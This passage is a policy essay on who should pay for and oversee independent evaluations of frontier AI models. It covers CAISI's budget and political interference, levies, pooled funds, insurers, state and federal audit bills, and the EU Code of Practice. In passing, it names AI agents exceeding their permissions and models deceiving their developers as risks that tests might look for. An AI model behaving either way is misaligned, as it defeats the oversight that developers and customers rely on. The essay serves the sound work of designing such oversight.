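Governments struggle to match AI companies' salaries. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, told Congress in July 2026 that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants to attract them for "tours of duty", or temporary government jobs. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* describes a Senate bill, introduced in February, that would widen the government's authority to hire technical AI experts and require audits of temporary fellows.

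Short-term hiring makes recruitment easier but brings back a conflict of interest that public funding was supposed to remove. A tester who expects to join a developer in two years has a personal reason not to offend it. A waiting period before former testers could work for companies they had tested would reduce this conflict, but it would also make the job less attractive.

CAISI is also vulnerable to political change. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration dropped "safety" from the name in June 2025, and officials said the change reflected a new focus on innovation and standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman behind the bill, said many of the institute's functions had stayed the same, but it was unhealthy for each administration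 to start a new agency. Britain also dropped "Safety" from its institute's name in 2025, replacing it with "Security".

More serious interference followed in 2026. In April, the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. In May, the Commerce Department deleted a section of its website about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Transformer, which reported all three events, discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, the largest donor to AI safety work.

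The halt to publication matters most for anyone relying on public testing, because the public may not even know that CAISI has tested a model, let alone what it found. A developer that edits METR's reports at least has to let METR disclose that it did so.

Officials can also ignore the findings. CAISI appears to have tested one of Anthropic's models a few days before the government's export controls took it offline in 2026. Transformer reports that the decision came from a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and that CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little effect on it. Transformer adds that many people consider CAISI's technical staff among the strongest in Washington, so a lack of expertise probably doesn't explain why the evaluations had so little influence.

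Governments have their own reasons to want favourable results. The Commerce Department's stated mission is to "create the conditions for economic growth and opportunity for all communities", which could conflict with issuing a warning that would delay an American company's best product. Foreign models may face the opposite bias. CAISI has published a comparison of China's DeepSeek with leading American models, and readers might reasonably wonder whether an agency that promotes American industry would be equally strict with both. This doesn't show that the comparison was unfair, but it is a reason to publish the methods and let outsiders repeat the tests.

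Some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, War or State. Energy has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, but every department has its own interests. A military agency, for example, might want to keep a model's dangerous ability secret in order to use it. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* recommends a range of independent evaluators with varied funding, so that testing does not collapse when one public body loses its budget.

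### The proposal for $100 million a year

The Great American AI Act, a draft bill from June 2026, would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from fiscal 2027 to 2029. Obernolte wrote it with Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending bill.

The draft stalled, partly because it would have overridden state laws on frontier AI more broadly than most Democrats would accept. Its sponsors have tried to pass parts of it separately. One part, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would make CAISI permanent by law. The House science committee advanced it on 25 June, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. The vote was unanimous, but this version provides only $20 million a year.

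Accounts differ on why the larger sum was dropped. FedScoop reports that Obernolte offered an amendment for $100 million and withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. Transformer reports that a procedural rule limiting how much a bill can allocate to an agency stopped such amendments before anyone formally introduced them. Both accounts could be true if Obernolte raised the amendment only for discussion. He still said in July that CAISI would eventually need close to $100 million a year, and the committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the amendment.

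CAISI's $100 million would be small by federal standards. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $81 billion for the departments and agencies it covers, including Commerce. CAISI's funding would be roughly 0.12% of that.

In July, the two sponsors turned another part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that by 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte.

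Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so supporters of the $100 million will have to reintroduce the proposal. Lofgren's support suggests that it could do well in the new House, but President Trump could veto it, and the administration would still run CAISI. Unless the law also required CAISI to publish its findings, Congress could pay for much more testing without the public learning the results.

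## Could pooled funds, levies, insurers or customers pay instead?

A 0.1% levy on the recent sales of OpenAI and Anthropic alone would raise about $131 million a year, more than the combined funding of the British and American testing institutes. If an independent body collected the money and appointed the evaluators, developers would pay for testing without choosing who tests them. Insurers and business customers could also pay, but mainly for tests of everyday failures, because neither would bear most of the losses from a catastrophe.

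### How a pooled fund works

In a pooled fund, several payers give money to a separate body, which chooses the evaluators and pays them. Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed one for AI in their Tech Policy Press article of July 2025. Their AI Assessment Fund would work roughly like this:

1. Each leading developer contributes a fixed share of its capital expenditure on general-purpose AI, for example 0.05%. Donors can add to the pool.
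2. An independent nonprofit holds the money and takes advice from the industry and from civil society.
3. The nonprofit decides which evaluators qualify, based on their track record and internal security, and which methods it accepts.
4. For each job, the fund selects an evaluator and pays it.
5. After a set period, a different evaluator takes over.

At 0.05% of capital expenditure, a developer that spends $19 billion would pay about $10 million a year, and one that spends $100 billion would pay $50 million. Koivula and Tlaie say this is in the same range as the average audit fee of an S&P 500 company. They want the Frontier Model Forum to bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding, perhaps by expanding its AI Safety Fund. An outside nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, originally ran that fund, and a similar arrangement could ease antitrust concerns about competitors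 pooling money.

They cite Germany's TÜV as a precedent, a group of inspection organisations that now check cars, medical devices and much else. In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery, killing one person. A qualified technician could have found the fault, but regular inspections were not yet common. More than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, without waiting for the state to force them.

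The precedent is encouraging, but boiler owners had a stronger reason to cooperate than AI developers do. An exploding boiler wrecks its owner's factory, while most of the people an AI model could harm have no connection with its developer. The technicians also knew what a faulty boiler looked like, whereas AI evaluators often have to invent their tests.

The fund would remove the developer's power to pick a lenient evaluator, as the central pool did in the Gujarat experiment, but it would not give the evaluator any access. Koivula and Tlaie propose secure computing environments for testing, a protected channel through which evaluators can report interference, and sanctions for companies that retaliate. The fund would probably need contributors to agree in advance to admit whichever evaluator it appoints.

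The fund would also need rules for when a contributor leaves. Suppose it needs $60 million a year and three developers split the cost in proportion to their revenue. Developers with revenue of $80 billion, $50 billion and $20 billion would pay $32 million, $20 million and $8 million. If the second one leaves, the fund can keep charging 0.04% of revenue and lose a third of its income, or it can keep its budget and raise the other two bills by half, to $48 million and $12 million, which gives those developers a reason to leave as well.

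A contributor that can leave therefore has influence over the fund, even if it has none over the evaluator. To keep a $20 million contribution, a fund might avoid appointing the evaluator that the contributor dislikes most. Long notice periods and a reserve would weaken the threat of withdrawal. Compulsory contributions would largely remove it, which is the main argument for a levy.

### What a levy would raise

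Revenue is the simplest base for a levy. Anthropic reported annualised revenue of $81 billion as of 31 October 2026 in the filing for its stock market listing, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) puts OpenAI's at about $50 billion at the end of November. These figures are unaudited, and they may have changed since, because annualised revenue projects recent sales over a whole year.

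Quarterly revenue gives a lower estimate. Anthropic reported $16.96 billion for the third quarter. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* attributes OpenAI's figure to an unnamed person, and the company declined to comment on it.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Levy of 0.1% | Levy of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest annualised revenue | $50 billion | $81 billion | $131 million | $13.1 million |
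| Third quarter of 2026, times four | $40 billion | $68 billion | $108 million | $10.8 million |

The lower rate would make a modest difference, raising slightly less than the $15 million that CAISI has for 2026, the same amount METR asked donors for. The total would also be close to the £11 million ($14.8 million) that the British government promised for an AI Assurance Innovation Fund, according to MLex's *UK setting up AI assurance fund, investing in regulatory capability* (2025).

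The higher rate would greatly expand the field's funding, raising more than AISI's roughly $90 million and CAISI's $15 million combined. Brundage and colleagues argue more generally that even a small levy could support a substantial expansion of AI auditing.

AVERI's fundraising target gives an estimate of how many people each levy could pay for. According to AllMind AI, a news aggregator, AVERI set out to raise $13 million for 14 staff over two years, or about $460,000 per person per year. At that rate, the 0.1% levy would pay for about 280 people and the 0.01% levy for 28. Only the 0.1% levy comes near the hundreds of auditors that Stein and colleagues thought a country like the United States might need. AVERI researches standards and policy, so an evaluator that also has to buy computing and software flaws could hire fewer people for the same money.

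The year the levy is based on matters almost as much as the rate. IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.6 billion. A 0.1% levy on the previous year's revenue would have cost it $4.6 million in 2026, compared with $81 million at its October revenue pace. For an industry growing this fast, quarterly collection would keep the fund's income closer to the amount of AI in use.

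Revenue is also a poor measure of danger. Brundage and colleagues mention Safe Superintelligence, which does not prioritise releasing products. A revenue levy would take little from such a company, however capable its models became. Including capital expenditure, as Koivula and Tlaie's proposal does, would cover a developer that builds its own data centres but could miss one that rents them.

Total spending on computing, owned or rented, might be a better base for a levy. According to Prothom Alo, Anthropic's computing bill for the first six months of 2026 was almost $9 billion, so a 0.05% levy on it would have raised about $4.5 million. The law would have to define any base carefully, because OpenAI and Anthropic have historically calculated even their revenue differently.

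### Drug companies, listed companies and banks

Several regulated industries already pay the bodies that oversee them. Under a 1992 law, for example, American drug companies pay the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their applications to sell new drugs. The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* lists a fee of $4.6 million in fiscal 2027 for an application that requires clinical data, and half that for one that does not. Companies also pay a yearly programme fee of $416,857 for drugs already approved.

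The FDA sets these fees so that 20% of the revenue comes from applications and 80% from programme fees, according to a Federal Register notice. Programme fees are charged yearly, so the agency's income depends less on how many companies apply. RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* puts the base revenue for fiscal 2027 at about $1.52 billion, more than eleven times what a 0.1% levy on the two AI developers would raise.

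Even this system has trouble keeping fees steady. A sharp fall in fee-paying applications in fiscal 2022 helped push fees up by nearly 25% two years later (Pink Sheet's *PDUFA Fees Push Higher In FY 2024, While Biosimilar Fees Race Downward*). For fiscal 2025, the FDA limited the increase by using a ten-year average (Citeline's *US FDA Corrects Errors, Limits PDUFA Application Fee Increase*). In fiscal 2017, by contrast, the FDA had to credit surplus revenue back to the industry, which cut the main application fee by more than 14% to $2.04 million (Pink Sheet's *PDUFA Fees Forced Down For FY 2017 Due To Refund Provision*). An AI fund with half a dozen contributors would face larger swings, so it would need a large reserve.

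Drug companies pay fees to the FDA, which promises to meet performance goals in return, and reviews became much faster after 1992. The effect on quality is disputed. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs, although FDA staff challenged the data.

The fees also expire. FDA's *FY 2023 – FY 2027 PDUFA Five-Year Financial Plan* shows that the current law covers the programme only until the end of September 2027. Every five years, the agency negotiates new goals with the industry while its income is at stake. This is a subtler form of capture than a company paying for a favourable review, since no single applicant can withhold its fee. An AI levy would avoid this if it had no expiry date, or if its goals did not include deadlines for evaluators.

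Listed companies fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American audit regulator, in a different way. Each company owes a yearly fee based on its stock market value. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves the Board's budget, which was about $400 million in 2025. Anthropic, which sold shares to the public in November 2026, will also have to pay.

The fee covers the inspection of auditors, while companies still hire and pay their own auditors, so it costs much less than paying for every audit. Speed matters less than in drug reviews because the Board inspects audits after they are finished. The evidence on quality is mixed, since the Board's inspectors still find poor work two decades after it began.

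The Board's worst known scandal involved jobs rather than fees. In 2018, American prosecutors charged former Board employees and partners at the accounting firm KPMG over leaked lists of audits the Board planned to inspect. Some of the leakers had moved to KPMG or wanted jobs there. A fund for AI evaluations could have the same problem even if its income were independent, especially because developers pay so well.

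National banks pay fees twice a year to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises them. Larger banks pay more in total but less per dollar of assets, and banks in poor condition pay a surcharge. The fees supply nearly all of the agency's budget of more than $1 billion, so its examiners, unlike CAISI's testers, do not depend on a yearly funding vote in Congress.

A bank can sometimes choose its regulator, though not its examiner. Until 2011, a second agency, the Office of Thrift Supervision, was funded by fees from the savings institutions it supervised. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, switched to it from the Comptroller in 2007. Washington Mutual, the largest institution it supervised, failed in 2008, and Congress later abolished the agency. The housing crash would have hurt mortgage lenders under any supervisor, so the fees may not have caused the failures. But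 an agency that loses income when a bank leaves has a reason to be accommodating. Two competing funds would have the same reason to accommodate AI developers if developers could choose between them.

### Why an insurer wants the truth, up to a point

An insurer loses money if it underestimates or overestimates a risk. Suppose it covers up to $100 million of damage caused by a company's AI agent, and the true chance of a full claim is 2% a year, so the expected cost is $2 million a year. If a lenient evaluator puts the chance at 0.5%, the insurer will charge too little and lose about $1.5 million a year on average. If an alarmist evaluator puts it at 5%, the insurer will charge too much and lose the customer to a better-informed rival.

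Brundage and colleagues therefore think that payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention. An insurer could also influence evaluations without paying for them. It could let the developer pay but require an evaluator from the insurer's list, or offer a lower premium to companies that pass a credible test, as Koivula and Tlaie suggest.

An insurer's incentive to pay for safety tests weakens as the possible harm grows, because the policy limits how much the insurer pays. With a limit of $100 million, an accident that does $100 million of damage costs the insurer the same as one that does $100 billion. The insurer therefore has no financial reason to pay for a test that shows which of the two is possible, though everyone else would want to know the result.

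AI accidents may also happen to many customers at once. Fire insurance works because fires rarely break out in a thousand towns at the same time, so premiums from customers who have no fire cover the claims of those who do. If thousands of companies use the same model and it fails, their claims could all arrive in the same week.

Anthropic has warned its investors that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that the company's insurance has already failed to fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic also disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without limit.

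Many insurers are trying to avoid AI risks altogether, and an insurer that has excluded a risk has no reason to measure it. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026.

However, exclusions can also create a market for separate cover. National Law Review notes a similar pattern with cyberattacks, which traditional policies covered without mentioning them until insurers excluded them and separate cyber insurance eventually developed. Companies that lose their AI cover may want to buy it back, and the seller will need to know how risky their systems are.

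In 2025 the startup Armilla began offering insurance through Lloyd's of London against losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Someone has to assess the tool at the start. Another startup, the AI Underwriting Company, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own standard. It has also helped to fund AVERI, according to AllMind AI, and two of the company's staff co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*.

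These insurance schemes are mostly for businesses that use AI, and the cover can be narrow. Bloomberg Law warns that some policies cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, while others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain. The black-box exclusion could rule out most frontier models, since Anthropic concedes that developers cannot fully control what their models do.

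Insurers are therefore more likely to pay to test whether a customer service agent gives away refunds than to look for signs that a model is deceiving its developer. Brundage and colleagues similarly see a role for insurance mainly in covering the everyday risks of using AI systems. They want governments to decide quickly which exclusions insurers can use, and to require AI companies that sell to government to carry explicit cover for AI risks.

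Stronger liability laws would give insurers a reason to care about somewhat larger accidents. If courts could make a developer pay for more of the harm, it would want a higher coverage limit, and its insurer would have more to lose. But this effect stops once the damage exceeds what the developer and its insurers can pay together.

### Customers as payers

Business customers could afford to contribute. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers each pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, and about 250 pay more than $10 million. More than half of the Fortune 500 pay at least $100,000, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026). If 11,900 customers each paid $1,000 a year into a fund, it would collect $11.9 million a year.

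Few customers would pay for tests voluntarily, because each would benefit whether or not it paid. The exceptions are the very largest customers. Anthropic's top five supplied about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion each on average. A company spending that much could easily pay $1 million for its own test, and could make access for its evaluator a condition of the contract.

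Such a customer would probably test for problems that could hurt its own business, such as data leaks, faulty code and agents that exceed their permissions. These tests are useful to others, but they leave out harms to people who are neither the customer nor the developer. Some customers might prefer weak safeguards. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in those nine months came from customers who broke its usage policy or terms.

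Regulated buyers are more promising. A hospital or a bank may have to show its own regulator that the AI it uses is safe, and so has reason to want a thorough test by someone the regulator trusts. Governments could go further by refusing to buy AI services for health or defence unless the developer has passed an audit of a stated depth. Brundage and colleagues recommend such a rule, but note that it would not affect developers that don't sell to governments.

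A surcharge on every customer's bill would ensure that all customers contribute. At 0.1%, a company that spends $100,000 a year on AI would pay $100. The developer would collect the money and pass it to the fund, so in practice this would be a levy on revenue that customers could see on their invoices. Developers would probably pass on part of an ordinary levy through higher prices.

Combining payers may work better than choosing one. A levy could pay for tests of catastrophic risks, and insurers and customers could pay for tests of the products they insure or use. Brundage and colleagues list such combinations among the options.

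### Control, free riding and small developers

It is reasonable to worry that incumbent developers could end up running the AI Assessment Fund, which is supposed to be independent of them, because the Frontier Model Forum would assemble the fund's founding members and provide its initial funding. If developers helped write the rules on who qualifies as an evaluator, they could exclude their harshest critics without interfering in any particular test.

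The usual remedy is to give outsiders most of the seats on the board. Brundage and colleagues propose that the body that would oversee AI auditors have varied funding, substantial representation from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and board members whom several governments can appoint and remove. The same rules would suit a fund. The fund would still need technical advice from developers, who know their models best, but it could publish that advice and its reasons for rejecting an evaluator.

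Free riding is harder to prevent in a voluntary fund. A developer that stays out saves its contribution and still benefits from published methods and greater public trust in AI. Anthropic told investors that additional safety testing could affect its competitive position and that it could not guarantee the rest of the industry would take similar precautions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

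A compulsory levy would fund testing, but funding is the smaller part of the problem. In the second quarter of 2026, a 0.1% levy would have cost Anthropic $11.6 million, or about 1.2% of its operating profit of $974 million. A month's delay to a new model could cost it far more. A government would have to require testing as well as payment to stop developers from gaining an advantage by avoiding tests.

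Foreign developers could also escape the levy, particularly those that give their models away and earn little in the country that collects it. The fund could still test any model that is free to download, as METR did with DeepSeek's, but the contributors would bear the cost. They might resent paying to examine a rival's model, but they would benefit if customers learned from the results that it was less safe than theirs.

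An exemption would protect small developers at almost no cost to the fund. If the 0.1% levy applied only to revenue above $1 billion, OpenAI and Anthropic would together pay $129 million instead of $131 million. A developer with revenue of $1.2 billion would pay $200,000, and a startup would pay nothing.

Small developers should be exempt from paying for the test but should still be tested, because a small company can train a dangerous model. Brundage and colleagues worry that startups without the capacity to undergo even a basic audit might give up launching products. A fund could cover the fee, but the startup's engineers would still spend time answering questions and setting up access. The fund could reduce that burden by testing small developers only when their models reach a stated level of capability.

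## Can governments license private evaluators and let developers pay them?

Governments can license private evaluators, but a licence protects the public only if the government can tell when an evaluator has done poor work. European medical device regulators and American aircraft regulators both delegated much of their checking and missed serious failures when they supervised the checkers too lightly.

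By December 2026, California had passed a voluntary scheme for approving AI evaluators, and Illinois had required annual audits starting in 2028 without licensing the auditors. A federal bill that would combine licences with compulsory checks had not passed.

### From regulatory markets to licensed verifiers

The idea comes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In their "regulatory markets", a government sets the outcome it wants and licenses private regulators that seem able to achieve it. Companies must buy the services of one of these regulators but can choose which. The regulators compete on price and method, and the government withdraws the licence of any that fails to deliver the outcome.

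An independent verification organisation (IVO) is the present form of the idea. It has a narrower job than Hadfield and Clark's private regulators, because it checks a developer's safety work and recommends changes but leaves punishment to the government. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains the fullest version, which would work like this:

1. The Commerce Department writes licensing rules within 180 days of the bill becoming law. A new Under Secretary for AI Security runs the scheme.
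2. An organisation that wants a licence submits a plan covering its tests, methods, staff and subcontractors. The Under Secretary can license it only after finding that the plan is adequate and that the organisation is independent of the AI industry.
3. Each "very large" developer retains a licensed IVO. Money presumably changes hands here, from the developer to the IVO, because the bill mentions no other payer.
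4. The IVO assesses the developer's safeguards and reports at least every six months. It must send each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time.
5. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will fix. The IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether the fixes are enough, which the developer must pass on to the Under Secretary.
6. The Under Secretary revokes the licence if the IVO misled the department, lost its independence, let its methods go out of date, or verified models whose safeguards turned out to be inadequate. In the last case, the IVO can keep its licence by showing that it found the weakness and recommended adequate fixes, which the developer failed to make.

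Sending reports to both parties at once is a big improvement on the embedded evaluations of late 2026, in which the developer can redact a report before anyone outside sees it. Under the bill, the developer could still redact the public version, but the Under Secretary could read the full report and rule on whether a redaction was excessive.

### What the FRONTIER Act leaves open

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the House sent it to two committees the same day. It will lapse in January 2027 if it has not passed by then.

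The bill would require "large" developers, those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years, to have an annual audit of whether they had followed their own published safety framework. The auditor would not need a licence. "Very large" developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over the same period, would also need an IVO to judge whether their safeguards were good enough.

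Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 alone would put it well over the higher revenue threshold. But each tier has a revenue threshold as well as a spending threshold, so a developer with almost no revenue, as Safe Superintelligence may be, would avoid both duties however much it spent.

The bill explicitly lets developers pay for the annual audits. It bars payment that depends on the result, and neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The bill leaves the conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs to the Commerce Department. An IVO that earned all its income from AI developers would struggle to show that it was independent of the AI industry. If the department interpreted independence strictly, IVOs would need donors or public money, and the bill provides neither.

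Nothing in the bill's section on IVOs stops a developer from replacing one whose reports it dislikes, so an IVO still has a reason to go easy on a developer to keep it as a client. The Commerce Department could reduce this problem by requiring developers to get its consent before dismissing an IVO, or by fixing the length of each appointment in advance.

The bill's safety standard may be even harder to apply. A model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the size and probability of both. Suppose a model will bring $200 billion in benefits and could cause a disaster costing $10 trillion. If the chance of the disaster is 1%, the expected loss is $100 billion and the model passes. At 3%, the expected loss is $300 billion and it fails. No existing test can reliably distinguish a 1% chance from 3%, so two honest IVOs could reach opposite conclusions.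 An IVO accused of leniency could also defend almost any verdict as a reasonable estimate.

Victims would have little chance of successfully suing a careless IVO. The bill makes IVOs immune from claims over catastrophic harm caused by models they assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. This immunity is broader than the protection Brundage and colleagues proposed for auditors who follow best practices in good faith, since it would also cover negligent ones. The threat of losing the licence would have to be the main deterrent to negligence.

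The government would have stronger tools against developers, including fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary could then suspend a model's development or use for 45 days under a provisional order or 90 days under a final one.

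### California's voluntary scheme

California's SB 813 uses the term IVO for something much weaker, and no developer has to hire one. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. The law gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating IVOs and the procedures for suspending them.

IVOs can accept payment from the company they assess "at reasonable market rates", provided the payment does not depend on the result. They must not depend on that company in their operations or management. Each year, they must report to the agency and the legislature on their methods and on any funding changes that affect their independence.

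The original bill offered developers much stronger legal protection for taking part than the final law does. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a version that gave developers civil immunity for harm caused by certified models. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that one draft did this by presuming that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to rebut. Under the final law, an audit carried out to an identified standard is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide it.

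Removing the legal protection makes the scheme safer but less attractive to developers. The protection would have given them a strong reason to look for the IVO most likely to certify them, and a lenient IVO could have left victims without compensation. Developers will now probably hire IVOs mainly to impress customers or prepare for later laws.

AB 1405, which Newsom signed the same day, covers auditors more generally. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public register of AI auditors by January 2029, after which unregistered auditors may not sell or conduct the audits the law covers. Auditors will pay an annual fee to help fund the register. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor or refer it to the attorney general.

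An earlier draft of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final version only bars them from seeking, negotiating or accepting a job there during the audit. An auditor could therefore finish a favourable report on a developer and apply for a job there the next day. Given how much developers pay, the waiting period was worth keeping.

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier draft of AB 1405 as premature. Its representative, Laura Bennett, argued that there were no objective standards for judging AI auditors, so a register would encourage inconsistent work (Citizen Portal). The criticism is fair, since customers may mistake registration for a mark of quality. But standards may develop faster once a state has a list of auditors and collects complaints about them. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum sees the two laws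 as preparation for compulsory audits (MLex, 2026).

### Illinois's compulsory audits

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compares Illinois's SB 315 with the California and New York laws and finds that only the Illinois law requires independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

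Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must retain an auditor every year. The rules on money are almost identical to those for annual audits in the FRONTIER Act, so the developer can pay the auditor. The lead auditor must sign the report, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days.

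The auditor's main job is to check whether the developer has published a safety framework, followed it and reported its risk assessments. The law lists the topics a framework must cover but does not set the level of risk at which a developer must stop. A developer that follows a lax framework could therefore pass the audit, while one that narrowly misses its own demanding standard could fail.

Illinois does not license its auditors. They must have "demonstrated competence" and follow generally accepted auditing standards, but frontier AI has no standards comparable to those in accounting. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general are entitled to the redacted report, which makes it hard for them to judge the auditor's work. They should at least be able to inspect the full report and the evidence behind it.

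Developers will also need their first Illinois auditors on the same day California's criteria for designating IVOs are due. Illinois could use those criteria to decide which auditors are competent, but only if California finishes early. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors wrote it to override state laws on third-party AI audits, including SB 315, so Illinois's audits may never begin if it or a similar bill passes.

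### The European code and the White House accord

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but developers must comply with the Act whether or not they sign. Most leading American developers signed the code's chapter on safety and security, though Meta refused.

Developers that signed that chapter must have independent outside evaluators test their most capable models for serious risks to society. The two main exceptions are for a model that is similar to, and at least as safe as, one already shown to be safe, and for a developer that searched early and in good faith but could not find a qualified evaluator. After release, the developer must also give a suitable number of evaluators free access to the model, including a version with few safeguards and the model's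 chain of thought.

The developer chooses the evaluator. The Code does not set a fee or specify who pays, but it defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. California's law uses a very similar definition but omits the word "financial". California probably left it out because it lets IVOs charge the companies they assess, although a modest fee would not necessarily make an evaluator dependent.

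Nobody licenses evaluators under the Code. A developer must include outside evaluators' reports in the safety documents it sends to the EU's AI Office, or explain why it used no outside evaluator. The Office can then question weak testing and, under the Act, appoint its own experts. This gives the EU some control over quality without a licensing system, provided the Office has enough staff to read the reports closely.

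The table compares the main terms on money and oversight.

| Text | Who appoints | Who pays | Conflicts barred | Who checks the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act: annual audit (proposed) | Developer | Developer may pay | Financial interests; pay tied to results | No licensing body |
| FRONTIER Act: IVO (proposed) | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Unstated; presumably the developer | Left to Commerce Department rules | Commerce Department, which can revoke the licence |
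| California SB 813 | Whoever wants an assessment | Assessed company may pay | Pay tied to results; operational or management dependence | State agency, which can end the designation |
| California AB 1405 | Unstated | Unstated | Job-seeking during the audit; interests that impair independence | State agency, which can remove the auditor from the register |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer may pay | Financial interests; pay tied to results | No licensing body |
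| EU Code of Practice | Developer | Unstated | Financial, operational or management dependence | No licensing body, but the AI Office receives the reports |

These texts all leave the choice of evaluator to the developer. One of the central changes in the Gujarat experiment on pollution audits was to take that choice away from the audited firms. The texts rely mostly on banning obvious conflicts of interest, and some add the threat of losing an official approval.

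In the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, six companies promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but the accord carries no such threat. A company that hired a weak auditor, or dismissed a strong one, would risk only embarrassment. The accord could still be useful if it creates demand for auditors before the Illinois requirement begins.

### When does a market reward careful auditors?

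Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Both eyes open*, modelled when a market for good AI auditing could survive. They assumed that a government wants to encourage auditing but cannot tell good auditors from bad ones in advance, and that good auditing costs more. In their model, AI companies can learn to behave safely under a good auditor and take risks under a bad one.

They used evolutionary game theory, in which companies and auditors tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most. More profitable strategies therefore replace less profitable ones in the market, even if nobody plans ahead.

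The model's main warning concerns paying auditors mostly for catching unsafe behaviour. If good auditors make companies behave safely, there is little left to catch, and the auditors can no longer cover their costs. Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. Let *c* be the extra cost of a thorough audit, *u* the chance that the company is behaving unsafely, *p* the chance that a thorough audit catches it, and *B* the bonus for a catch. Thorough auditing adds to the auditor's profit only if

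*u* · *p* · *B* > *c*

Suppose a thorough audit costs an extra $1 million and catches 80% of unsafe behaviour, and the auditor earns a $10 million bonus for catching it. If half of companies are unsafe, the expected bonus is $4 million, which more than covers the extra cost. Once good audits have reduced the unsafe share to 10%, the expected bonus is only $800,000, so auditors start cutting costs and companies can take risks again.

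Bova and colleagues recommend rewarding every auditor except those that the government finds have missed unsafe behaviour they should have detected. In the simplified version, an auditor earns a reward *R* but loses it with probability *q* if it does superficial work. Thorough work pays if

*q* · *R* > *c*

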